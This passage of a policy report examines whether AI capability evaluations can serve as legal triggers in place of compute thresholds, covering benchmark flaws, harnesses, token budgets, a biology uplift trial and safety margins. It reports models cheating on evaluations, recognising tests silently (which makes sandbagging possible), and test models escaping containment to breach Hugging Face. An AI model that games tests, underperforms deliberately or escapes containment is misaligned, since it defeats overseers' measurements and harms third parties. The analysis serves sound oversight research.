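0.75^5 ≈ 0.24

A trigger that is much too weak could therefore still produce five successes and no failures about a quarter of the time. The real record is even less informative, because nobody has independently established which of the models were over the relevant thresholds.

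False positives are also hard to count, because neither a dangerous model with working safeguards nor a harmless model with unnecessary ones causes a disaster. To tell them apart, testers would have to retest models after release, with better tools and more time, and compare the results with the original decisions. They would also have to retest models that the trigger had cleared. The NSA may be building up the records for such a comparison, but while those records stay classified, lawmakers can't cite them publicly to argue for or against a capability trigger in statute.

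## How reliable are capability evaluations today?

Outsiders can check published capability tests but not the NSA's classified benchmark. Researchers who checked published tests in 2026 found large errors in several well-known ones. Errors lead to false negatives when they understate a model's ability and to false positives when they overstate it.

### Scoring and ceilings

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. It uses about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long a skilled person would need for each. It then fits σ, the same S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues used, to the model's results:

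chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50 percent, so h is its 50 percent time horizon.

In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and ran into cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness, and the result depended on how it scored those attempts:

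| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting the attempts as failures assumes the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, while leaving them out removes several of the most informative long tasks. If a law concerns hacking ability, breaking into the test's grading system might even count as evidence of that ability.

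A measurement this poor can still settle some legal questions. Sol would exceed a 4-hour threshold under every scoring rule, even at the bottom of the widest interval, but whether it exceeded a 24-hour threshold would depend on which rule was used.

METR still judged that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that this review didn't change its conclusions but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

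The test also has a ceiling. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Only 31 of the tasks take a person 8 hours or more, even after METR doubled that number in January 2026, and none takes more than 30 hours. An estimate near this limit therefore depends on a few tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

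In March 2026 METR showed how sensitive its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, about 12 hours, was to the data used. When a METR analyst changed the model's occasional failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the model's record had improved. Without those failures, the fitted curve could drop more steeply among the hard tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate to just over 7 hours.

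Models have also reached the ceiling of some cybersecurity tests. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 almost always completed its longest narrow cyber tasks, which take a person up to 12 hours. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench but 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, another security benchmark, according to the software developer Simon Willison. A test with a ceiling is still useful if the legal threshold is well below it, because a perfect score shows that the model has crossed the threshold. But if the law also sets a threshold above the ceiling, similar to OpenAI's Critical level, the test can't show whether a model has crossed it.

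### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When OpenAI released Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results on the same games with two different harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
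| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. A law with an 80 percent threshold would cover Astra at every effort level with the adapter, but at none with the Standard harness.

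OpenAI had complained in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the Standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support its point, and ARC Prize now reports both results.

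Comparing scores from different harnesses can be badly misleading. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet made the mismatched comparison in its own launch coverage.

If a regulatory trigger depends on how models rank against each other, the regulator has to test them all with the same test harness. A test for a dangerous ability should instead allow whatever a malicious user could get, including both of the disputed settings, which OpenAI offers to any developer who uses its current interface.

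### How much effort the testers make

Testers also have to decide how long to let a model work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, measured how much this matters in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They gave six models much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks, summarized a run's history when it grew too long, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. In half of the runs, they told the model whether each answer was right.

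| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
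| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Feedback explains part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, which was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. The usual budget for programming was already large, so the small gains there don't show that effort is unimportant. On HealthBench, though, the models stopped improving early, so testers can be more confident that a longer run wouldn't have changed the score.

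The effect is much larger in cybersecurity. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. For the leading models, this rises from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the token budget increases from 2.5 million to 50 million. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues studied were still improving on AISI's narrow cyber tasks at the 50-million-token limit, so their scores are lower bounds.

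Newer models also gain more from a larger token budget. Over the past year, the trend in the best models' cyber horizons was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If a regulator kept the smaller budget for consistency, the test would understate each new generation's capabilities by more than the last, and a fixed safety margin would gradually become too small.

Even the tests with larger budgets don't measure the most that testers could get from a model. McFadyen and colleagues chose simple techniques that work on any benchmark and didn't build special tools for each one. A determined attacker might build such tools for a single target.

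### Faulty questions and leaked answers

In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix 500 real software problems, and automated tests check each fix. Human experts screened the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, which covered the 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem.

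OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the benchmark problems it audited. The most common fault was a test that required a detail the problem description never mentioned. One test looked for a function with a particular name, so a correct fix that used another name failed. The 82 faulty problems make up about 16 percent of the full benchmark, and the true share may be higher because OpenAI audited only the problems that o3 often failed.

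Leaked answers raised scores. The coding problems come from public code that developers also use to train models. OpenAI probed models from three companies, and each could reproduce details of some problems or the original human fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. A regulator who saw a score of 80 percent couldn't tell how much the faulty tests had lowered it or the leaks had raised it.

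OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best model had scored 80.3 percent, so if only about 70 percent of the tasks are sound, it must have passed some of the broken ones. This can happen because some of the faulty tests accept incomplete fixes.

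Mathematics benchmarks have had similar trouble, even with original problems written by experts. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final update, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. In the hardest group, Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the original 50.

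Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which summarizes Epoch AI's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, probably because every model faces the same faulty answer key. Faulty questions are therefore less of a problem for a trigger based on rank than for one based on a fixed score, where the correction alone could push a model over the threshold.

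Newer tests can avoid some of these faults. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) uses 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026, so no solution existed to leak. A computer program checks each proof, so the test needs no answer key. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved 3 percent. This design depends on automatic verification, which nobody can do for advice on growing a virus.

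### From a written test to a laboratory

Even a flawless test may measure something that has little effect on the risk of harm. AI models now outperform experts on several written biology tests, including some on troubleshooting experiments. Until recently, hardly anyone had checked in a laboratory whether these models help novices.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial. Of 153 participants with almost no laboratory experience, 77 were randomly given access to leading AI models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had the internet alone. The AI models ran without safety classifiers. Everyone had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, with no technical guidance, to attempt tasks that simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in virus.

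The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) did so, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The AI group's rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

This null result doesn't show that AI made no difference. The interval runs from a fall of about three-quarters in the chance of success to a 2.6-fold rise. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

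In the earlier hypothetical case of ten groups a year, a rise of that size would lift each group's chance of success from 1 percent to 2.6 percent and add about 160 expected deaths a year. By a standard formula, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each arm, about four times as many as this one had, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

The trial does exclude some of the more alarming possibilities. Hong and colleagues had planned for 40.4 percent of the AI group and 18.8 percent of the internet group to finish. Only 4 of the 77 people in the AI group did, so it's very unlikely that mid-2025 models could get anything like 40 percent of novices through this work in eight weeks. But the internet group also did much worse than planned, so the result is better evidence of how hard the work is than of how much AI helps.

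Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 percent of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. An analysis of all the tasks together, which the researchers added after the trial, estimates that AI raises the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The interval around that estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the result is also consistent with no benefit.

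Written tests probably overstate how much AI helps a novice, because experts write the questions. An expert knows what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. In the trial, the AI models often gave incorrect DNA sequences for the assembly task, and novices had little way of noticing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching.

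The trial's conditions differed from those of real misuse. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks, which made success easier than it would be for an attacker. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, could work only during set sessions, and used models released no later than August 2025. A patient attacker with a 2026 model could get more help, but this trial can't show how much more.

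### Models that recognize tests

Testers assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in normal use. That assumption is weaker if the model can tell when it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked the models which were which.

One study measured how well models distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three companies' model families scored highest in its family. The style of the model that wrote the real-use records affected the results, so small differences between models mean little.

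Models can recognize a test without mentioning it. When AISI asked Claude Opus 4.6 after each interaction whether it had been a test, the model identified 45.5 percent of tests, up from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. Yet it raised the subject unprompted in only 2.3 percent of cases, down from 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5 (*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, 2026). Testers who only looked for such remarks in the models' reasoning would have concluded that the newer model recognized tests less often.

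These figures measure whether models recognize tests. They don't show that released models deliberately fail tests of dangerous abilities, but recognizing a test would make deliberate failure possible. It can also help a model cheat. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a model that guessed which benchmark it was taking and used the reasoning ability being tested to get around the test.

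Together with weak harnesses and small budgets, this means that a low score usually proves less than a high one. A model can fail for many reasons other than lacking the ability, but it can't easily pass a well-guarded test without it. Suppose testers examine 200 models, half of which have a dangerous ability. The test misses 30 percent of the capable models, and 5 percent of the others pass by cheating or from leaked answers:

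| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Have the ability | 70 | 30 |
| Lack the ability | 5 | 95 |

In this invented example, 93 percent of the 75 models that pass have the ability, as do 24 percent of the 125 that fail. If enough answers leaked, high scores would no longer be more reliable than low ones. Even an accurate high score shows only that the model can do the tasks on the test, as the laboratory trial illustrates.

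Low scores are weaker evidence about a model's capabilities than high scores. This is a problem when tests are used to decide which models a law covers, because every model that scores low is exempt. A law that used capability tests only to add duties would rely mainly on high scores.

### Results that held up

Many test results have held up when checked. AISI and the security company Irregular each have their own cyber tasks, and both saw models begin to solve hard tasks that earlier models could almost never solve. Both also found that recent models need large token budgets to perform at their best, as AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports. The two organizations published the work together, so their results aren't fully independent, but a quirk in one set of tasks can't explain why they agree.

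AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks for a model to attack, are also repeatable. One of them, The Last Ones, breaks an attack into 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI can run each new model on the same network several times and count the steps it completes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leveled off early, while Mythos Preview completed most of the steps. No model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens, so AISI also knows roughly how many tokens the test requires.

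METR's measurements seem more reliable when a model is well within the range of its tasks. In 2025 it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. This fitted the existing trend, and METR judged the model a low-risk step beyond GPT-5. In 2026 METR reviewed its statistical methods and found that most reasonable alternatives gave results inside the published intervals. Those intervals are wide, often a factor of two in each direction, but they seem to reflect the uncertainty accurately.

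### Which tests could support a legal decision

Cybersecurity tests provide the best support for a legal finding that a model has a dangerous ability, because a computer can confirm that the model broke in and another tester can repeat the attempt. A failed attempt is good evidence of safety only if the model had a large budget and its results stopped improving before the budget ran out. The tests also cover only part of a real attack, as AISI acknowledges in ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, so they are weaker evidence of whether a model meets a threshold as demanding as OpenAI's Critical level.

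General benchmarks are good enough to draw up a shortlist of leading models if every model is tested with the same harness and token budget. They are too imprecise for a precise legal cutoff, because a larger token budget alone can change a model's score by more than the gap between a covered model and an exempt one.

Current tests can show that a model handles AI research tasks lasting several hours, but not whether it could do the work of a research team. METR's time horizon would be a poor legal measure of that ability because the latest models are at or near the limit of what it can measure. Results in one field may not carry over to another. METR found that time horizons for visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks.

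Biology has the weakest tests relative to the harm at stake. A high score on a written test is a good reason to require more testing or temporary safeguards, but it doesn't show that a novice could make a pathogen with the model's help. The one large laboratory trial was too small to rule out that using a model doubles the chance of success, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. The public evidence isn't enough for a regulator to prove that a 2026 model is dangerous in biology, or that it is safe.

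## How good and how early must a test be before it can replace compute?

A capability test can replace a compute threshold only if its mistakes do less harm than the threshold's and its results arrive while regulators can still act on them. The test doesn't have to be perfect, since compute thresholds also miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones.

### The conditions

The most detailed official conditions are in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on models with systemic risk. The Code is for developers the AI Act already covers, so in effect it sets conditions for safeguard triggers.

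Developers who sign the Code agree that their evaluations will have internal and external validity. Internal validity means that a score reflects the model's ability rather than faults in the test. A regulator could check this by having experts audit a random sample of questions, correct the faulty ones, and see whether the corrections move any model across the legal threshold. External validity means that the result holds outside the test. To show this in biology, researchers would have to run laboratory trials with several models and find that those with higher test scores help novices more.

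Signatories also promise reproducible results. For a legal trigger, two teams testing the same model need to put it on the same side of the threshold, even if their scores differ. A legislature could require agreement on, for example, 19 of 20 models before relying on a test. The sample should include plenty of models close to the threshold, because almost any test can sort models far from it.

For elicitation, the Code requires testers to be at least as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model. They get access to the version with the fewest safety restrictions, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks. A separate team could then test the model with more time and money. If it raised the score by no more than the safety margin, that would show the first effort was enough. The gap between two teams can be large. Heim and Koessler cite estimates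 that improvements made after pre-training can raise capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

A test also has to resist manipulation. Companies have an incentive to inflate benchmark scores, which they use in advertising, but a legal trigger would reward low scores. Regulators could compare a model's results on published questions with its results on secret ones of the same difficulty. They could also give testers some models secretly trained to fail, and count how often the testers recover the hidden ability. A general benchmark has some protection, because a company that lowers its score to avoid the law also makes its product look worse, unless it can submit a different version for the legal test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking ones the company has selected.

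Signatories agree to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or an early search finds nobody qualified. Such searches could well fail because the field is small. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialized nonprofits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate advanced AI.

Suppose a team of five needs 20 business days to test one model for one danger. Testing 200 models for the four dangers that the Code specifies (CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation) would take 80,000 person-days. That is about 364 people working for a year, or roughly the whole field. Testing 30 models would take about 55 people. Having enough evaluators wouldn't be sufficient, since those who depend on a developer for future access may soften their findings. Matching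 results from teams the developer neither chose nor paid would be better evidence of independence.

Coverage is harder to demonstrate, because a set of tests for known dangers can't show that no danger has been left out. Signatories therefore add open-ended testing to look for unexpected behavior. A regulator could also apply a proposed trigger to past models, including specialized biological ones, and count how many of the models it cleared later contributed to serious incidents. Because there have been few serious incidents so far, finding none would be weak evidence of good coverage.

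Tests also have to be affordable for developers of harmless models. Brundage and colleagues warn that small startups might abandon products if they can't afford an audit. The Code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation for a particular risk if its model scores no higher than an accepted reference model on inexpensive benchmarks and nothing else suggests that the new model is riskier. A scope trigger would be affordable enough if most harmless models could be cleared by a comparison like this.

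The remaining condition is legal certainty. Heim and Koessler argue that a first filter must use something regulators can measure easily and early, which in their view ruled out capability evaluations in 2024. To show that this has changed, developers could predict before training whether their models will reach the test's threshold, and regulators could compare the predictions with the results. Frequent updates to the test would make prediction harder. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the European Commission hadn't committed to updating its compute threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Bertuzzi presents this as a conflict between keeping the rules current and keeping them predictable. A capability test would probably need new questions more often than a compute threshold needs revising, so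 regulators would face this conflict more often.

Most of these conditions are stricter when the test decides whom the law covers:

| Condition | For a safeguard trigger | For a scope trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A high score must reliably show the ability | A low score must also reliably show its absence |
| Repeatability | Testers can repeat a borderline test while temporary safeguards apply | Different teams must agree on whether the law applies |
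| Elicitation | The developer already has a duty to give access | Testers need access to models the law doesn't yet cover |
| Resistance to manipulation | Regulators can check results against the developer's records | The test must detect deliberate failure without those records |
| Independent checking | Enough testers for a short list of models | Enough testers for every model that might qualify |
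| Coverage | A test for each danger the safeguards address | A test or rule for every kind of dangerous model |
| Cost | Affordable for a large developer | Affordable for any developer who has to take the test |
| Legal certainty | A result before release | A reliable forecast before training |

### The cost of each kind of mistake

How accurate the test must be depends on the consequences of its mistakes. In a hypothetical example, 10 of 200 models are dangerous. A compute threshold alone catches 9 of them but also covers 40 harmless models. Testing every model instead catches 8 of the 10 dangerous models (80 percent sensitivity) and clears 171 of the 190 harmless ones (90 percent specificity).

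| | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 1 | 40 |
| Testing every model | 2 | 19 |

Let M be the cost of missing a dangerous model and D the cost of designating a harmless one. Testing is better if:

2M + 19D < M + 40D, which simplifies to M < 21D

The test misses one more dangerous model than the compute threshold does but avoids 21 needless designations, so it is the better choice only if missing that model does less harm than making those designations.

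Suppose a needless designation costs $2 million, so the break-even point is an expected cost of $42 million from leaving a dangerous model outside the law. California's definition of a catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion in property damage. Compute is therefore the better trigger if leaving a dangerous model outside the law raises the chance of a $1 billion incident by more than 4.2 percentage points.

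The same test can be good enough to trigger safeguards but too weak to determine scope. If a safeguard trigger misses a model, the developer still has reporting duties, so M might equal only 10 needless designations. Testing then does as much harm as 39 needless designations, compared with 50 for compute. If a scope trigger misses the model, M might equal 100 needless designations, which raises the totals to 219 for testing and 140 for compute.

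This calculation leaves out the cost of the tests. If each test costs a tenth of D, the cost of a needless designation, 200 tests add 20D, and testing is better only if M is less than D. A cheap first round, like the one Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, would reduce the cost of testing.

Faster exemptions would also make it harder for tests to outperform a compute threshold. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting technically knowledgeable regulators exempt companies quickly. If regulators correctly exempted 20 of the 40 harmless models, the total for compute would be M + 20D, and testing would again be better only if M were less than D. In the EU, a provider that contests its designation bears the burden of proof, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The chairs who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter asked the Commission to make this process fast and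 reliable. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties.

A legislature that doesn't want to put a value on missing a dangerous model could require the test to miss no more of them than a compute threshold does. In the example, a test with 90 percent sensitivity would meet that standard. The standard gets easier to meet as compute becomes a worse predictor of danger. If better training methods cut the number of dangerous models the threshold catches from 9 to 7, the existing test, with 80 percent sensitivity, would miss fewer dangerous models than the threshold and cover fewer harmless ones.

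Regulators would have trouble getting real numbers for this calculation. To measure sensitivity, they would need a set of models they already know to be dangerous, and no such set exists for biology. The choice of M and D is also partly political. Brundage and colleagues observe that people differ over whether they would more readily tolerate unnecessary audits or missed dangers.

### Acting before a model exists

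Timing is a separate condition, because even a perfect test can't match compute's availability before training.

The EU's compute threshold can require a provider to notify the Commission before training is complete, Orrick notes. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider must do so within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or reasonably foreseeing that it will, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess risks and maintain cybersecurity throughout a model's lifecycle, which, as Freshfields explains, the Commission treats as starting with the first large pre-training run.

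A trigger tied to a model's release can come very late. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. Some models are never released to the public, and one of them was at the center of the most serious AI security incident of 2026.

In July, several models that OpenAI was testing hacked their way out of the test environment (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release (Underhill, 2026, *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*). Redwood Research, which investigated the attack independently, attributed roughly 5 percent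 of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun previewing to outside partners in June.

A release-time trigger could have applied to Sol but not to the research model. A compute-based law can have the same gap. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points out that Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and that the duty to report serious incidents applies to models already on the market. He finds no clear channel for reporting the July incident to the EU's AI Office. Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, also concludes that internal research models and pre-market testing generally fall outside the Act.

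Lawyers disagree about how much the exemption covers. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reads Article 2(8) as excluding pre-training and later improvements to a model from the Act. But it also describes at least four interpretations under which the Act could cover internal deployment, for instance when a company makes an AI system available for its own use in the EU. Those interpretations might not apply here, because OpenAI was evaluating the models and not using them for ordinary work.

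The incident therefore doesn't prove that compute is the better trigger. OpenAI was already a covered developer, and the chairs of the Code cite its o3 model as an example of a model with systemic-risk obligations, but no reporting duty applied during testing. Replacing compute with a capability test at release would make this problem worse, because a company with no other covered model would have no duties until release.

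The incident also exposes a circular problem, because how securely a developer should contain a model during testing depends on how good the model is at hacking, which the test is meant to measure. For the first test, the developer has to rely on something available earlier, such as the model's training compute or the previous model's abilities. Küsters notes that the most demanding capability evaluations happen before a model reaches the market, and compares this with aviation, where independent investigators cover accidents on test flights as well as certified ones.

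### Tests during training

One way to get capability results sooner is to test the model while it is still training. Developers save copies of the model at intervals, so they can test a recent copy without waiting for the final one. Signatories to the Code agree to run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at points they set in advance, which they can define by time, stage of development, training compute or other measures.

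If a developer tests after each doubling of training compute, it does half of its training between the last two tests. Testing every two weeks would shorten that gap. But a partly trained model usually hasn't had the reinforcement learning that makes it good at long tasks, so its score may be a poor guide to what the finished model can do. The lighter tests also don't have to meet the Code's full standards for rigor and elicitation.

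An early high score would still be useful for safeguards, because the developer could tighten security and containment before continuing. It works less well as a scope trigger, because regulators would first need a rule about who must run these tests.

### Forecasts from smaller models

A developer can also estimate a capability before the main training run by training several small models with the same methods, measuring how performance rises with compute, and extending the trend to the planned size. The EU already lets providers contesting a designation submit scaling laws, the measured relationships between compute and performance, along with benchmark results.

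A modest error in a capability forecast can make a dangerous model look safe before it is trained. In an invented example, small models trained with 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP can complete tasks that take a person 30 minutes, 2 hours and 8 hours. Task length rises fourfold with each tenfold increase in compute, so the forecast for a 10^26 FLOP model is 32 hours. If the danger level is 40 hours, the planned model looks safe. But if the last increase is fivefold, the model reaches 40 hours.

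Some abilities appear abruptly, as arithmetic did in GPT-3, and a trend fitted to models without the ability can't show when it will arrive. Average benchmark accuracy is also easier to predict than whether a particular model will be able to guide a novice through making a virus. Heim and Koessler's judgment that capability forecasts are "highly unreliable" is two years old, but forecasters should still have to show that their forecasts have improved.

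They could do so by recording forecasts before training and publishing the results afterward. The most important number would be how often a model that was supposed to stay below the line crossed it. If a method makes that mistake one time in ten, its chance of getting 30 such forecasts right in a row is:

0.9^30 ≈ 0.04

Thirty forecasts without an error would be reasonable evidence of an error rate below 10 percent. But Kumar and Manning projected only 24 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026, and many of those came out before anyone published a forecast. A useful record may take years to build unless it includes smaller models, whose results might not apply to the largest ones.

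Forecasts could help sooner if the law used them cautiously. Signatories to the Code already estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk tier that any of their existing models has reached, and they can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution. A law could cover any developer whose range for a planned model includes the danger level, so that uncertainty would lead to coverage rather than exemption. Developers would then have a reason to submit ranges too narrow or too low, so the regulator would need to compare earlier forecasts with results and widen the ranges of developers with poor records.

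### Repeat tests after release

A test result can also become outdated after release, as users give the model better tools and more inference compute. Ansari treats training-compute thresholds as only a preliminary screen because they don't capture these later improvements, and neither does a capability test that developers run only once, at release.

Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to state the assumptions behind it and to expire automatically when an important one no longer holds. Major product changes and serious incidents would lead to new reviews. For a capability trigger, a certificate could specify the tools and inference budget used in the test. If users later got access to much better tools, the developer would have to test again.

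Signatories to the Code also agree to monitor models after release and to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, including to a version with fewer safety restrictions. Developers generally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. This could reveal when a test done at release was wrong, which would give regulators some of the evidence they now lack about models that tests miss.

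Retesting helps less with open-weight models because the developer can't withdraw them after release. Before releasing one, a developer would therefore need a more reliable test or a larger safety margin.

### How large the safety margin must be

Even frequent tests leave gaps, so the trigger has to be set below the danger level. Al Ramiah and colleagues say that evaluations would need a substantial safety margin until the science improves, even if regulators used them only to adjust a compute threshold. Under the Code, the margin has to account for possible capability gains after the test, weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. The Code doesn't say how large the margin should be, but a simple calculation can give a figure.

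Suppose the length of tasks that a developer's best model can complete doubles every 4 months, and regulators require a test every 6 months. Between tests, ability grows by a factor of:

2^(6 ÷ 4) ≈ 2.8

If models become dangerous when they can complete 40-hour tasks, the trigger has to be near 14 hours (40 ÷ 2.8), because a model just below the trigger would be able to complete 40-hour tasks at about the time of the next test.

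| Time between tests | Growth between tests | Trigger for a danger level of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 24 hours |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 14 hours |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 5 hours |

If the test itself takes a month, the next result arrives 7 months after the last measurement, and the trigger has to fall to about 12 hours. If testers also draw out only half of the model's real ability, the trigger has to fall to about 6 hours. The regulator could also be wrong about the trend. If task length actually doubled every 3 months, a model just under the 14-hour trigger would reach about 57 hours after 6 months.

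Frequent testing would allow a higher trigger, but only if the test is reliable at that level. METR considers its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so a trigger at 14 hours is barely within range and one at 24 hours is outside it. A regulator using METR's test today would need the lower trigger even with testing every three months.

A large margin also brings harmless models under the rules. On the assumed trend, a leading developer's models would take six months to go from 14 to 40 hours, which is the warning period the margin is meant to provide. But a smaller company whose models stayed at 20 hours could remain covered indefinitely without ever building a dangerous one. Compute thresholds need a margin too. Heim and Koessler suggest a factor of about ten to allow for later improvements in post-training, which would lower a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to 10^25.

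Regulators could cover fewer harmless models by using each score to set the date of the next test. On the same trend, a developer whose best model can complete 5-hour tasks would reach 40-hour tasks in about 12 months, while one at 20 hours would reach them in 4 months. The first developer could wait most of a year before testing again. The second would need a new result within 4 months or before its next major training run, whichever came first.

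## How could compute, capability and company size be combined in tiers?

A law could combine all three measures, using compute to decide which models to test, the test results to decide what protections each model needs, and the developer's size to decide how much work to require. Which models such a law misses depends on how good each measure is and how the law combines them.

### Four ways to join compute and a test

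The design with the most support uses compute as the first filter, so testers examine only the models above the compute threshold. The developers of these models all have a few basic duties, such as incident reporting, and must also put safeguards in place if their model scores high.

A law could instead treat the measures as alternatives and cover any model that exceeds the compute threshold or scores high enough on the test. Or it could cover only models that do both. In a fourth design, the law covers models based on compute alone, but regulators use test results to move the threshold.

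In the invented example of 200 models, 10 are dangerous. The compute threshold catches 9 of those and 40 harmless models, while testing every model catches 8 and 19. To combine the two, suppose that their errors are independent, so the test is equally accurate above and below the compute threshold. A law that requires both then catches:

10 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 7.2 dangerous models

40 × 0.1 = 4 harmless models

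A law that accepts either one catches every model that at least one measure flags:

9 + 8 − 7.2 = 9.8 dangerous models

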